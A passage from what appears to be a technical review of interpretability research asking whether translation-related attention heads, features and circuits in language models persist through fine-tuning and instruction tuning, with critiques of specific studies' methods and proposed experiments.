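Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key vectors that a head compares to compute its attention weights, and $d$ is their length. The mask $m_j$ is $-\infty$ if token $j$ is in the blocked context, which makes the token's attention weight zero, and 0 otherwise.

If the model can't translate when blocking starts at layer 5, the earlier layers haven't yet transferred enough information about the task to the new sentence. If it translates as well as usual when blocking starts at layer 20, that information is already there. The researchers started blocking one layer later each time. Translation quality stayed near zero at first, rose steeply over a few middle layers, and then levelled off at what they call the task recognition point.

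In LLaMA-7B and its chat version, translation quality levelled off at around layer 18 from English to French and layer 14 from French to English. The published version, *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version, and found the levelling-off points at about layers 16 and 13. Neither pair showed a noticeable difference between the base and tuned models. Tuning mainly made the model more robust to early blocking when only the examples were blocked and the instruction was still available.

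This is good evidence that tuning leaves the broad sequence of processing intact, but it is much less precise than a comparison of heads. The researchers judged the levelling-off points from curves, and elsewhere the preprint by Sia and colleagues gives them as layers 13 to 15 for the Llama models, so a shift of two or three layers could go unnoticed. Each layer has 32 heads, so the curves could be identical even if one head in layer 15 read the target language from the examples before tuning and a different head in that layer did so afterwards. The experiment also leaves the new sentence visible, so it doesn't test heads that retrieve source words.

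The layers match those reported by Zhang and colleagues, who found most of the crucial heads of LLaMA-2-7B in layers 12 to 20. Some of these heads attend to the name of the target language. Blocking the context for one head at a time within those layers, in both the base and the tuned model, would show whether the two models use the same heads to process it.

The researchers attached a trainable gate to every head in two base models, GPT-Neo and BLOOM, and penalized the models for keeping gates open. Only about 10 percent of the gates closed, so they concluded that translation does not depend on a "few" specialised heads. Patching experiments, which seem to contradict this, measure something different. If a head helps the model write grammatical French, its gate has to stay open even if the head does nothing specific to translation, whereas patching against a similar prompt cancels out such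 general contributions. The number of gates that close also depends on the size of the penalty.

In the same two models, Sia and colleagues fine-tuned one layer at a time on 800 examples, which they considered too few to teach the model much about translating. Training worked best in the early and middle layers, often near the start of the steep rise in quality. This supports the idea that translation fine-tuning helps partly by making the model recognise the task more reliably, which could happen without changing the heads that link source and target words.

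### Retrieval-transition heads

Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) did find a possible difference between base and tuned models. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, they looked for heads that take a fact from a text in one language and help express it in another. They hid a sentence in a long English text and asked the model about it in a different language. One such sentence recommended a walk in Chaoyang Park as the best thing to do in Beijing. If the model answered in German, a head got credit when it attended most strongly to "walk" as the model wrote "Spaziergang". For answers in English, they used a Chinese text.

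A head's score is the share of evaluated tokens for which it gets this credit, and a head that scores at least 0.01 counts as a retrieval-transition head. The method resembles how token alignment heads are scored, except that the prompt contains a question about the text instead of a translation request. It also uses another language model to match words across languages. When a human checked those matches for English and Chinese, about a third of the credited ones were wrong.

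The researchers tested the heads' causal importance only in instruction-tuned models. In Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, masking the top 25 heads lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems from 60.7 to 6.7 percent, averaged over four languages. Masking 25 random heads lowered it to 52.0 percent, and masking 25 ordinary retrieval heads, which copy words from the text, lowered it to 38.9 percent. Accuracy on the English problems alone fell from 73.2 to 3.6 percent, although solving them doesn't require a second language. Either these heads do something broader than moving information between languages, or the model processes even English problems through the same mechanism.

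The masking that Patel and colleagues describe also has a problem. They replace all of a head's attention scores with the same large negative number, assuming this brings every attention weight close to zero. But attention weights always add up to one, so equal scores give equal weights. If the code follows the formula, a masked head spreads its attention evenly over the text and keeps adding the result to the running sum. Some of the damage could then come from that unusual output and not from the loss of the head's normal function.

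The researchers mapped the 50 highest-scoring heads in each language for the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They found retrieval-transition heads in both models, but describe them as "primarily English language dominated". They do not report how much these heads overlap with those of the Instruct versions, and they did not mask any heads in the base models.

Tuning may have extended to other languages something the base models did mostly for English. That would count against persistence, since the heads important for German answers after tuning would not have been important for them before. But a head can be measured as important only when the model produces a suitable answer. A base model that reads a German question about an English text might reply in English or simply continue the text, so its German heads would have nothing to align. Lasnier and colleagues similarly found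 that in translation, hardly any head had an effect unless the prompt contained an example.

The five examples in Sia and colleagues' prompts could also explain why they found base and tuned models so similar, since examples show a base model what to do. A fairer test of retrieval-transition heads would give both models examples and make them process the same correct answer, then mask the same heads in each.

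### Translation-initiation features

Wu and colleagues worked with features instead of heads, and only in tuned models. Their aim was to find what makes Gemma-2-2B-IT start translating when a user asks for a translation. A sparse autoencoder represents the model's internal state at a given layer as a sum of feature directions, most of which are switched off at any one time:

$$\hat{h} = \sum_j a_j w_j + b$$

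Here $\hat{h}$ is the reconstructed state, $a_j$ is how strongly feature $j$ is active, $w_j$ is its direction, and $b$ is a constant. The autoencoder has 16,384 features per layer. The researchers prompted the model to translate 98 English sentences into Chinese and looked for features that were often active at the last word of the source, the name of the target language, or the end of the prompt.

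They then measured how the reconstructed state changes when a feature's activation is raised to a high value $\alpha$. From the equation above, that change is

$$v_j = (\alpha - a_j)\, w_j$$

Only the length of $v_j$ depends on the prompt, because $w_j$ is fixed, although the researchers describe $v_j$ itself as depending on the prompt. Each feature therefore pushes in the same direction on every prompt, and their consistency score can measure only how closely the directions of different features in a layer agree. The 45 features they kept are best understood as a group that pushes in nearly the same direction.

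The interventions give better evidence of what these features do. Doubling the activation of one feature in layer 12 reduced unfaithful output from 19.2 to 10.4 percent for English to Chinese. It also worked for languages not used to find the feature, with a reduction from 42.5 to 29.5 percent for Arabic. The model became more likely to introduce its answer with a phrase such as "Translation:", with the rate rising from 46.4 to 77.1 percent in the Arabic test. Without the intervention, its mistakes included replying conversationally or elaborating on the topic of the sentence. The feature may therefore work partly by overriding tendencies acquired in instruction tuning.

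The autoencoder that Wu and colleagues list for Gemma-2-2B-IT in an appendix was trained on the pre-trained version of the model. The directions that control translation in the tuned model thus come from a dictionary of the base model's states, which suggests that the base model already represented something similar. This doesn't show that the base model uses those directions to start translating, which the researchers did not test. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), a small base model had more features specific to tool use than its tuned version, yet steering it was ineffective.

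A matching test would need prompts, with examples if necessary, that get both the base model and the tuned model to translate. Researchers could then switch the same 45 features off and on in both models and compare the effects with those of other, equally active features. They would have to measure each effect relative to the model's own failure rate. They should also check that the autoencoder reconstructs both models' states about equally well, because otherwise a weak effect in one model might reflect poor reconstruction.

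Researchers would also need to repeat the search for features in the base model, in case it starts translating with features that tuning later replaced. Using the same autoencoder for both models would make this easier, because the directions would stay the same and only the activations and their effects could differ. With two separate autoencoders, researchers would first have to match the features. Crosscoders, which learn one set of features for several versions of a model, are a possible solution. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used them to follow features across pre-training checkpoints, and they could also be used to compare a base model with its tuned version.

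### Language-specific neurons and latent English

Changes in individual neurons could affect translation even if the important heads stayed the same. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) counts three types of neurons before and after multilingual alignment, which is further training that improves a model's abilities across languages. The types are neurons specific to one language, "language-related" neurons shared by several languages, and general neurons.

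After alignment, the early layers had more language-specific and language-related neurons and fewer general ones. In the middle layers, where the model reasons in a representation common to all languages, general neurons increased substantially and the other two types remained almost absent. In the layers after these, the aligned model relied more on language-related neurons than on language-specific ones. The last layers had more general neurons and fewer of the other two types.

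So further training can change how a model divides work among its neurons, including near the output, where it has to produce words in the right language. But these neuron counts can stay the same while which neurons are counted changes, or rise because more neurons have crossed a threshold. The training also targeted multilingual ability, so general instruction tuning might have much smaller effects.

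There is less evidence on whether tuning changes a model's latent use of English, meaning its tendency to pass through English-like representations when neither the input nor the output is English. Patel and colleagues based their choice of English as the usual source language on a 2024 finding by Wendler and colleagues that such representations appear in the middle layers. Patel and colleagues also found that models differ in how much they separate languages. In Phi-3.5-mini, 20.3 percent of ordinary retrieval heads worked only for English, compared with 7.1 percent or less in the other two models. They suspect that Phi's small size and synthetic post-training data caused this, but all three models were instruction-tuned, so the comparison can't separate the effects of tuning from those of pre-training.

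Researchers could prompt the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model to translate the French "nuage" into Chinese, then convert the state at each layer into its closest vocabulary tokens. If "cloud" appeared in the middle layers of the base model but not in those of the tuned one, tuning would have weakened the route through English. Components that turn English-like representations into Chinese might then matter less, even though the answer was still 云.

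### What released pairs can show

Developers rarely publish everything they used to train a model. For Llama 3.1, Patel and colleagues list multilingual data as 3.01 percent of the supervised fine-tuning mixture, which doesn't show how much of that data was translation. For Qwen2.5, even the non-English share of the pre-training text is an estimate (40 to 50 percent).

This limits what a released pair can show about causes. If the same heads were important for translation in both Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version, they might have survived training on unrelated tasks, or the tuning data might have included enough translation to keep them in use. A small amount could be enough. According to the Paper Notes summary, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the 1.3 percent of its multilingual data that depended most on alignment heads, and its chrF++ translation score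 fell from 43.87 to 41.33. Including that data three times raised the score to 46.68. If the heads differed between the two Llama models, the change could have happened at any training stage between the releases, or when the developers merged several models.

Released pairs are more useful for testing whether findings about a base model apply to its tuned version, because the answer doesn't depend on what caused the similarity. The comparison has to identify individual heads by layer and number, as Lasnier and colleagues did when they checked their heads against earlier lists for LLaMA-2-7B. Similar results in models from several developers would also make it less likely that one company's data explained them. An open recipe such as Tülu 3 would be better for finding out which kind of training preserves the heads, because researchers could count the translation examples in its data, remove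 them, and retrain the model.

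## Controlled fine-tuning on other tasks

Researchers who choose the training data can link a change in a circuit to a particular kind of training, which is rarely possible with models that developers release. Several groups have followed circuits through fine-tuning on arithmetic, logic and other tasks, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments the base model's circuit still accounts for most of the model's performance on the task after training, while in others most of the parts ranked as most important are new. One explanation is that circuits survive when the base model can already do the task and change when it can't. If so, translation circuits might survive for some languages and change for others, because the same model can be good at French and very poor at Wolof.

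### The same heads in four models

Prakash and colleagues tested entity tracking with prompts that listed the objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". LLaMA-7B named the right object on 66 percent of prompts, compared with 14 percent for guessing. Besides Vicuna-7B, they tested Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, both fine-tuned on the same arithmetic problems. Goat's training used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights, while FLoat's training updated the weights directly.

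| Model | Further training | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, base circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

The same 72 heads scored higher in both arithmetic models than in the base model, so the models' lower faithfulness doesn't mean training damaged the circuit. Faithfulness fell because the full models improved even more, which means some of the gain must come from heads outside the old circuit.

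The heads also kept their roles. "Position detector" heads act at the box label in the question and detect where in the list that box appeared. "Position transmitter" heads carry this position to the final token, and "value fetcher" heads use it to find the object and copy its name. The model therefore tracks the box by something like "the third item" rather than by its letter. These three groups had the same effects in all four models when the researchers patched in outputs from prompts that changed the object or its position. A fourth group, which seems to read the structure of the list, showed no clear effect in any of the tests, so its role is less certain.

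### Heads that training seemed to add

Prakash and colleagues then searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch and found 175 heads in each. The overlaps they list for the four groups add up to 54, so 54 of the base model's 72 heads (75 percent) reappear in each of the larger circuits. The Jaccard overlap is only 0.28, but it could not have exceeded 0.41 even if every original head had persisted, because the circuits differ so much in size.

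The researchers describe the new circuits as approximately a superset of the old one. This describes the heads that handle position well, but the matching group in each arithmetic model lacks 13 of the 40 value fetchers.

The researchers also conclude that fine-tuning added heads to the circuit, but this is less certain. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't set a cutoff, so the researchers chose how many to keep. They started with 90 heads for LLaMA and 200 for each arithmetic model, then removed those that contributed little. The larger starting lists probably explain part of the difference in circuit size.

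Many of the "added" heads were useful before the arithmetic training. When the researchers ran only Goat's 175 heads in the base LLaMA, accuracy was 77 percent, compared with 66 percent for both the full model and its own 72-head circuit. Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. FLoat's heads gave a smaller gain, to 69 percent. The researchers suspect that removing the remaining heads helped because some of them work against the right answer. But that can't be the whole explanation, since running the 72-head circuit also removes all the other heads and didn't improve on the full model.

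Another test suggests that the original circuit was incomplete. With the value fetchers removed, the 72-head circuit got no prompts right, but the full base model still got 19 percent right. The full model must have had other heads that could do some of the value fetching, perhaps as backups. Arithmetic training may have strengthened these heads without giving them a new function.

### Where the improvement lies

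To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues patched the outputs of one group of heads at a time from Goat or FLoat into the base model, using the same prompt for both. Patching the value fetchers raised the base model's accuracy to that of the tuned model. Patching the position transmitters also raised it well above normal.

They attribute the improvement mainly to the value fetchers, but these heads come last in the chain, so their outputs reflect everything earlier heads have done. If Goat finds the right object because its value fetchers receive a clearer signal about position, patching their outputs would still transfer the right answer. The experiment shows that the improvement is present in those outputs, but part of it may begin in earlier heads, as the result for the position transmitters suggests.

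The patches are still strong evidence of persistence, because the base model's later layers could use the tuned heads' outputs without any adjustment. The way these heads represent objects and positions therefore remained compatible with the base model after training.

### Tasks the base model does badly

In their circuit analysis of fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues chose tasks with more room for improvement. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on five kinds of math problem, including addition and finding least common multiples. The model solved 16 to 40 percent of the problems before fine-tuning and 80 to 99 percent after LoRA fine-tuning in one of their settings. They mapped the circuit before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it, using problems held out of the training data.

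Faithfulness was above 80 percent on every task at every stage except addition and subtraction before training, where it was 77.5 percent. A model can have a faithful circuit for problems it mostly gets wrong because faithfulness here measures whether the circuit reproduces the model's output, including its mistakes. The base model's circuit therefore consists of the parts that produce its mostly wrong answers, and these may differ from the parts that produce right answers after training.

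To compare how much nodes and edges changed, the researchers averaged the changes between consecutive checkpoints:

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_n}{n\,N}$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of nodes or edges that enter or leave the circuit in the $i$-th of the $n$ intervals between checkpoints, and $N$ is the number in the initial circuit. Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. The changes became smaller as training went on and accuracy levelled off. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, edges changed mostly in the middle layers, and the early layers changed very little.

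This measure counts an edge twice if it leaves and then returns, even though the final circuit is the same. The ratio also exaggerates rewiring, because random node losses alone would make edges change nearly twice as much as nodes. But the nodes that leave probably have few edges, so rewiring may still explain a good part of the change.

Wang and colleagues found better evidence that the edge changes are real by using them to guide training. They gave extra trainable parameters to the five layers whose edges had changed most, then trained the model again. Accuracy on number sequences reached 92.2 percent, compared with 81.7 percent when they chose the five layers at random. Choosing layers by their edge changes would not have helped this much if the changes were mostly noise.

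### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and colleagues argue that earlier studies found stable circuits because they used tasks the base model already did well, or fine-tuned it on general data. In those cases, fine-tuning might only need to add a few heads to an existing mechanism. On their account, the circuit is more likely to reorganize when a model starts out doing badly at a task and is trained on that task directly.

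The two methods also bias the results differently. Prakash and colleagues allowed the tuned circuit to be larger than the original, so they could find additions without losses. Wang and colleagues kept 5 percent of edges each time, so every edge that entered the circuit had to displace another. If fine-tuning strengthened 100 weak edges enough to enter the circuit and left all the others unchanged, 100 of the old edges would still have to drop out. The same training could therefore look like growth in one study and replacement in the other.

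The two studies agree more closely about components than about connections, their main point of disagreement. Wang and colleagues report that the components, or nodes, remained very similar through fine-tuning, even on tasks the base model usually failed. In the earlier study, Prakash and colleagues traced connections between groups of heads but did not compare them edge by edge.

### Forecasting which parts will matter

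*Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) makes the strongest claim that fine-tuning replaces a model's mechanisms. Some methods find the important parts of a base model and then train only those, as Zhang and colleagues did with translation heads. The paper argues that this can select the wrong parts for a new task, because the model has not yet developed the mechanism it will use.

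They propose to forecast each part's importance after training. First they train the model very slightly, on 1 percent of the data and at 1 percent of the usual learning rate, to find the direction in which the weights start to move. Then they extrapolate:

$$E_{\text{tuned}} \approx E_{\text{base}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

$E$ is a part's estimated effect on the answer, $\theta$ is the base model's weights, and $\Delta\theta$ is the small initial change in them. $S$ is the rate at which the part's effect changes as the weights move, and $K$ is how many times further than $\Delta\theta$ the weights are assumed to move. The formula averages the rates at the start and end of the move and multiplies the average by the distance.

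To test the forecasts, Chen and colleagues fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B on four tasks and compared the 50 parts with the largest effects. They ranked both weight matrices and individual weights, which are finer units than heads or MLP layers. The table shows the percentage of the tuned model's top 50 that was also in the base model's top 50 or in the forecast.

| Task | Matrices: base model | Matrices: forecast | Weights: base model | Weights: forecast |
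|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the word that followed an earlier phrase | 22% | 28% | 20% | 32% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" for a name | 18% | 36% | 24% | 34% |
| Choosing which of two people received something | 20% | 32% | 26% | 34% |
| Naming the next parameter in a code description | 24% | 28% | 20% | 30% |

The base and tuned models share only 9 to 13 of their top 50 matrices. That is still far more than the one or so expected by chance, since the ranking contains over 2,000 matrices. The study doesn't report how closely the lists would match if the researchers had fine-tuned the same model twice or used different prompts.

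The slightly trained model received about one thirty-thousandth of the full training, counting both the number of examples and the learning rate. Its overlap with the tuned model still differed from the base model's by up to 6 percentage points, or three of the 50 parts. Some parts near the cut-off therefore seem to enter or leave the list with almost no training.

Most of the top 50 parts may also have little effect. In the forecasts, the top ten parts account for nearly 90 percent of the total effect of the top 1,000. If effects are equally concentrated in the base and tuned models, the ten most important parts could all persist even if the two top-50 lists overlap by only 20 percent. Chen and colleagues don't say how many of the top ten are the same.

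The choice of tasks is a more basic problem. The abstract's claim is about new tasks, but an appendix groups three of the four tasks in the table among those on which the base model already had relatively high accuracy, and it describes the mechanisms for such tasks as largely intact. The results on those three tasks therefore don't test the claim, and they show low overlap where the base model's prior ability should have kept it high.

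The training results fit the claim better. When the researchers trained only the top 20 percent of weights in the base model's ranking, Boolean logic accuracy reached 87.5 percent, compared with 88.3 percent for randomly chosen weights and 98.5 percent for weights chosen by the forecast. On arithmetic, the corresponding figures were 55.8, 43.8 and 98.8 percent. Because the base model had almost no initial ability on either task, these results suggest that its ranking is a poor guide to where a new skill can develop.

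The size of these differences may depend on the training settings, because training every weight reached only 15.7 percent on arithmetic. Like the experiments that tuned selected translation heads, these results also show where training is effective, which may not be where the tuned model does the task.

### Work spread over more heads

Other studies suggest that fine-tuning brings more heads into use. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Rapid Generalization of SFT*, examined how SFT changes the influence of attention heads. Their 2024 preprint, *Supervised Fine-Tuning Achieve Rapid Task Adaption Via Alternating Attention Head Activation Patterns*, gives the details. They estimated the influence of head $h$ by multiplying its attention weights $\Gamma_h$ by the rate at which the model's loss $L$ changes with them:

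$$A_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Gamma_h^{\top}\frac{\partial L(x_i)}{\partial \Gamma_h}$$

After fine-tuning, influence was more evenly distributed across heads in all three models tested, on tasks in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every head has equal influence and close to 1 if a single head has all of it, fell from 0.50 to 0.33 in Llama3-8B, from 0.48 to 0.38 in Gemma-7B, and from 0.42 to 0.38 in OPT-6.7B. A few heads still dominated after training.

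This is consistent with fine-tuning adding heads to a circuit, but the Gini coefficient doesn't show which heads are influential. It could fall because new heads join the old ones or because the old ones lose influence. The estimate also relies on gradients, and the researchers did not remove the heads to check whether the models depended on them.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the changes for a complex task resemble a combination of the changes for simpler ones. They used least squares to fit the changes from learning to solve mathematical problems with code, using only the changes from a coding task and a mathematics task. The fit explained 97 percent of the variation across heads ($R^2 = 0.97$). Wang and colleagues found something similar for edges. A circuit for two-step arithmetic shared 69 of its top 100 edges with the combined circuits for the two steps, while the circuits for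 addition and multiplication problems shared only 51 with each other.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) fine-tuned a model on worked solutions to mathematical problems and mapped its circuit every 100 steps. Many new heads appeared, mostly in the middle and later layers, about half of them by step 100. Most remained in the circuit until the end, so they don't look like random fluctuations. But the trained models often overcomplicated their solutions and failed some problems they had previously solved. Fine-tuning can therefore add heads to a circuit even when the model already had some ability, and the new heads don't necessarily make it better at everything the old circuit could do.

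A model's hidden activations can stay very similar overall while these changes take place. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compares activations before and after SFT on MultiNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. After 1,600 steps, their cosine similarity (1 means the vectors point in the same direction) was 0.996 in layer 7, 0.991 in layer 13 and 0.962 in layer 22. This is some evidence against a wholesale reorganization, but it is weak evidence about any particular circuit, because a few heads can change the answer while adding only a small amount to the residual stream.

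### Does prior ability explain the results?

Under the prior-ability hypothesis, components persist when the base model can already do the task, and training replaces or rewires them when it can't. The entity-tracking results fit the first half, since LLaMA-7B could already track objects fairly well and most of its heads kept both their importance and their roles.

The second half has less support. Pythia's nodes stayed similar on problems it usually got wrong, although its edges changed more. In Mistral-7B, the top-ranked parts changed a great deal on tasks the model could already partly do. These exceptions are opposites, so moving the line between "can do" and "can't do" would not remove both. Differences in units and methods might explain them, but nobody has run the same test on all of these tasks.

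How much a model learns during fine-tuning may matter more than how accurate it was beforehand. Vicuna and Goat had the same base model and were tested on the same task, so prior ability can't explain why the old circuit was less faithful in Goat. Vicuna's accuracy rose by one percentage point and Goat's by 16. In most of these experiments the two explanations are hard to separate, because a model that starts with low accuracy also has more room to improve.

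Persistence is also hard to test when the base model can't do the task, because a component can persist only if it was already important for the task. When the base model gives wrong answers, a search may find the parts responsible for those answers, or mostly noise. Low overlap with the components found after training would then not be evidence that the model had replaced a working circuit. Lasnier and colleagues had this problem with translation, where hardly any head stood out when Qwen3 translated from English into Swahili.

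SFT on translation between major languages most resembles Chen and colleagues' experiments on tasks that Mistral could already partly do, because both train the model on the task itself. The low overlaps in those experiments are a reason to be cautious about the almost unchanged map that Zhang and colleagues reported. However, those tasks all use short prompts with one-word answers, so a model might learn shortcuts that bypass its original circuit, which would be much harder with varied sentences to translate. General instruction tuning includes little translation, so it is closer to the experiments on Vicuna and Goat, in which most of the circuit survived training on other material.

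### What the hypothesis predicts for language pairs

For high-resource pairs such as English and French, the hypothesis predicts that most of the base model's important heads will remain important after translation SFT, though some new heads may also become important. Running the base model's circuit alone in the tuned model should still give most of the tuned model's translation quality, and removing the old heads should still break translation.

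For low-resource pairs such as English and Wolof, it predicts more new heads and larger changes in connections, probably in the middle and later layers. No known experiment has tested either prediction by following translation heads through fine-tuning on both kinds of pair.

The contrast may be smaller than one would expect from the difference in translation quality, because language pairs share many heads. A model that writes poor Swahili may already have heads that preserve meaning when it translates into French. Training on Swahili could then leave those heads in place and mainly change the parts that produce Swahili words. When the model translates from Swahili into English, it can already write the target language, so training should change the parts that interpret the source the most. If so, researchers have to assess prior ability separately for reading the source, preserving the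 meaning and writing the target language.

To test whether fine-tuning extends an existing translation circuit or creates a new one, researchers could fine-tune two copies of the same base model, one on French and the other on Swahili, with the same number of sentence pairs. They should compare the copies at checkpoints where translation quality has risen by similar amounts, to separate the effect of prior ability from that of the amount learned. They could then identify the attention heads that matter for Swahili after training and check whether the base model used them for French. If it did, training extended an existing circuit to another language. If those heads had not mattered for any language, the model developed new translation components.

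## Base and instruction-tuned models compared on other tasks

No known study compares translation heads one by one before and after general instruction tuning. Researchers have made these comparisons for other behaviours, such as being influenced by a misleading number or treating a false statement in the prompt as true. In most of these comparisons, the same components matter before and after tuning. The connections between components change more, and so do the conditions under which a model uses them.

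### Questions with a misleading number

Anchoring occurs when an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* tests for it with 100 estimation questions, each with nine possible answers. When the right answer is 27 days, for example, either 15 (a low anchor) or 49 (a high anchor) appears in a sentence about a slot machine at the start of the prompt. A control prompt has a string of Xs in place of the number. The score is the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option that matches the anchor. The researchers used EAP-IG to rank edges by their effect on this score, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

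They then compared the top 5 percent of edges. The base and tuned circuits shared 64 to 66 percent of these edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.47 to 0.49. Two random sets of that size would share about 5 percent, so the circuits are clearly related. It is harder to tell whether tuning caused the differences in the remaining third.

Within each model, the circuits for low and high anchors shared 66 to 71 percent of their edges, although only the number in the prompt had changed. Instruction tuning therefore changed the circuit's edges only slightly more than replacing 15 with 49 did. Tuning could still have had a substantial effect, because a model may process low and high numbers somewhat differently. If two searches using low anchors and different questions shared 90 percent of their edges, for example, a drop to 65 percent would be large.

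The researchers also ran each circuit in the other version of the model. They kept the circuit's activations from the control prompt, took all others from the anchored prompt, and measured how much of the difference in score the circuit recovered. Averaged over circuits of all sizes, borrowed circuits recovered 0.90 to 0.99, about as much as a model's own circuits, while random edges recovered 0.25 to 0.33. But large circuits dominate this average. The results for circuits with only 5 percent of the edges are much less even:

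| Model tested | Anchor | Its own circuit | Circuit from the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | Low | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Qwen, base | High | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Qwen, tuned | Low | 0.89 | 1.86 |
| Qwen, tuned | High | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Llama, base | Low | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Llama, base | High | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Llama, tuned | Low | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Llama, tuned | High | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Random edges scored about zero, so every borrowed circuit contained something useful. But in four of the eight cases, the borrowed circuit recovered at least a third less than the model's own circuit, and the score of 1.86 overshot the target by 86 percent.

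Some of this unevenness is probably noise. When tested in base Qwen on low anchors, the tuned model's low-anchor circuit scored 0.29, but its high-anchor circuit scored 0.78. If the low score came from a change in how Qwen handles low anchors, the high-anchor circuit should not have done better. Small edge circuits are therefore risky to reuse after tuning, but their failures are weak evidence that tuning rewired the model.

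### Conflicts between memory and the prompt

Instruction tuning greatly changes how models respond to the false statements in Pandere and colleagues' prompts, such as the one about Lionel Messi. Some attention heads promote the answer in the prompt, and others promote the answer the model learned in training. The researchers gave the base and tuned versions of each model the same text, without a chat template, using 764 prompts for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B and 870 for Gemma-3-4B.

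Tuning reduced the rate at which the models accepted the false statement from 68 to 26 percent in Llama and from 65 to 22 percent in Qwen, with a similar drop in Gemma. But when a longer passage supported the same falsehood with invented details, the tuned models accepted it on 88 to 99 percent of prompts, and the base models on 98 to 100 percent. The tuned models could still follow the prompt, but whether they did so depended more on how it presented the falsehood.

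The circuit changed much less than the behaviour:

| Measure | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 heads favouring the prompt: number shared | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Top 10 heads favouring memory: number shared | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Top 50 edges: number shared | 38 | 28 | 35 |
| Prompt-following removed by suppressing five heads, base model | 46% | 64% | 95% |
| Prompt-following removed by suppressing five heads, tuned model | 38% | 55% | 92% |

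The last two rows show the drop as a fraction of each model's starting rate, and the two rows are similar. They are the best evidence of persistence here because they come from an intervention, and because intervening on random heads from the same half of the network had almost no effect.

The evidence about connections is weaker. Pandere and colleagues decided in advance to classify circuits as preserved or rewired by their overlap in heads, so a circuit with the same heads but entirely different edges after tuning would still have counted as preserved. The edge result also depends on the cut-off. In Qwen, the Jaccard overlap is 0.67 for the top 10 edges, 0.39 for the top 50 and 0.35 for the top 1,000.

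### Whether methods for base models carry over

Pandere and colleagues claim that methods developed on a base model also work on its tuned version. This is more plausible for some methods than for others.

Pruning has the most support, since it only requires knowing which heads to remove, and the suppression experiment shows that removal works in both the base and tuned versions. But the researchers don't state whether the five heads they suppressed in each tuned model came from the base model's list or the tuned model's own, and only using the base model's list would test transfer.

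Gupta and colleagues ran a clearer test on a related behaviour they call caving, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one ("I think the answer is B"). They identified eight heads behind caving in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then patched the same heads in models they had tuned from the Llama-3.1-8B base. This reversed 54 to 73 percent of the changed answers, compared with at most 3 percent for random heads. A list of heads can therefore transfer between models tuned separately from the same base, which makes it more plausible that a list found in the base would transfer to a tuned model.

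The strength of an intervention doesn't carry over as well. Suppressing five heads lowered prompt-following by 31 percentage points in base Llama but by only 10 in tuned Llama, so the base model's figure would overstate the effect in the tuned model about threefold.

One result is encouraging for steering vectors, which need more than a shared list of heads. Gupta and colleagues computed the average difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and its base model at one early layer, then added it to the base model. The base model then caved on 87 percent of test items, compared with 78 percent for the fine-tuned model, so its later layers could use a direction obtained partly from the tuned model. However, it answered 40 percent of questions correctly without a hint, compared with 79 percent for the tuned model, so adding the direction did not reproduce all the effects of tuning.

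Prompt format complicates the comparison further, because people normally use tuned models with a chat template. When Gupta and colleagues gave base and tuned models chat prompts, tuning seemed to increase caving in four of six pairs. With plain prompts, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. Four of the base models could barely answer questions in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. A method that transfers on plain prompts therefore needs testing in the format the deployed model uses.

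For translation, a base model's important heads are reasonable first candidates for the important heads in its tuned version. No known study has tested whether the average head outputs that Lasnier and colleagues used for steering would also transfer.

### Exchanging early and late layers

A more general test of compatibility combines the early layers of one model with the late layers of the other. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) gave a base model and a further-trained version of it the same prompt and had each generate its most probable next token until their outputs first differed. At that point, Zhou compared the logits of the two tokens under all four combinations of early and late layers, with both models split at about 60 percent of their depth.

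Let $Y(E, L)$ be the logit of the further-trained model's token minus that of the base model's token, with early layers $E$ and late layers $L$. The subscript $b$ stands for the base model and $t$ for the further-trained one. The measure is

$$C = \big[Y(E_t, L_t) - Y(E_t, L_b)\big] - \big[Y(E_b, L_t) - Y(E_b, L_b)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of installing the trained late layers above the trained early layers, and the second is the effect of installing them above the base model's early layers. A $C$ of zero means the late layers work equally well with either set of early layers, while a positive $C$ means they work better with the ones they were trained with.

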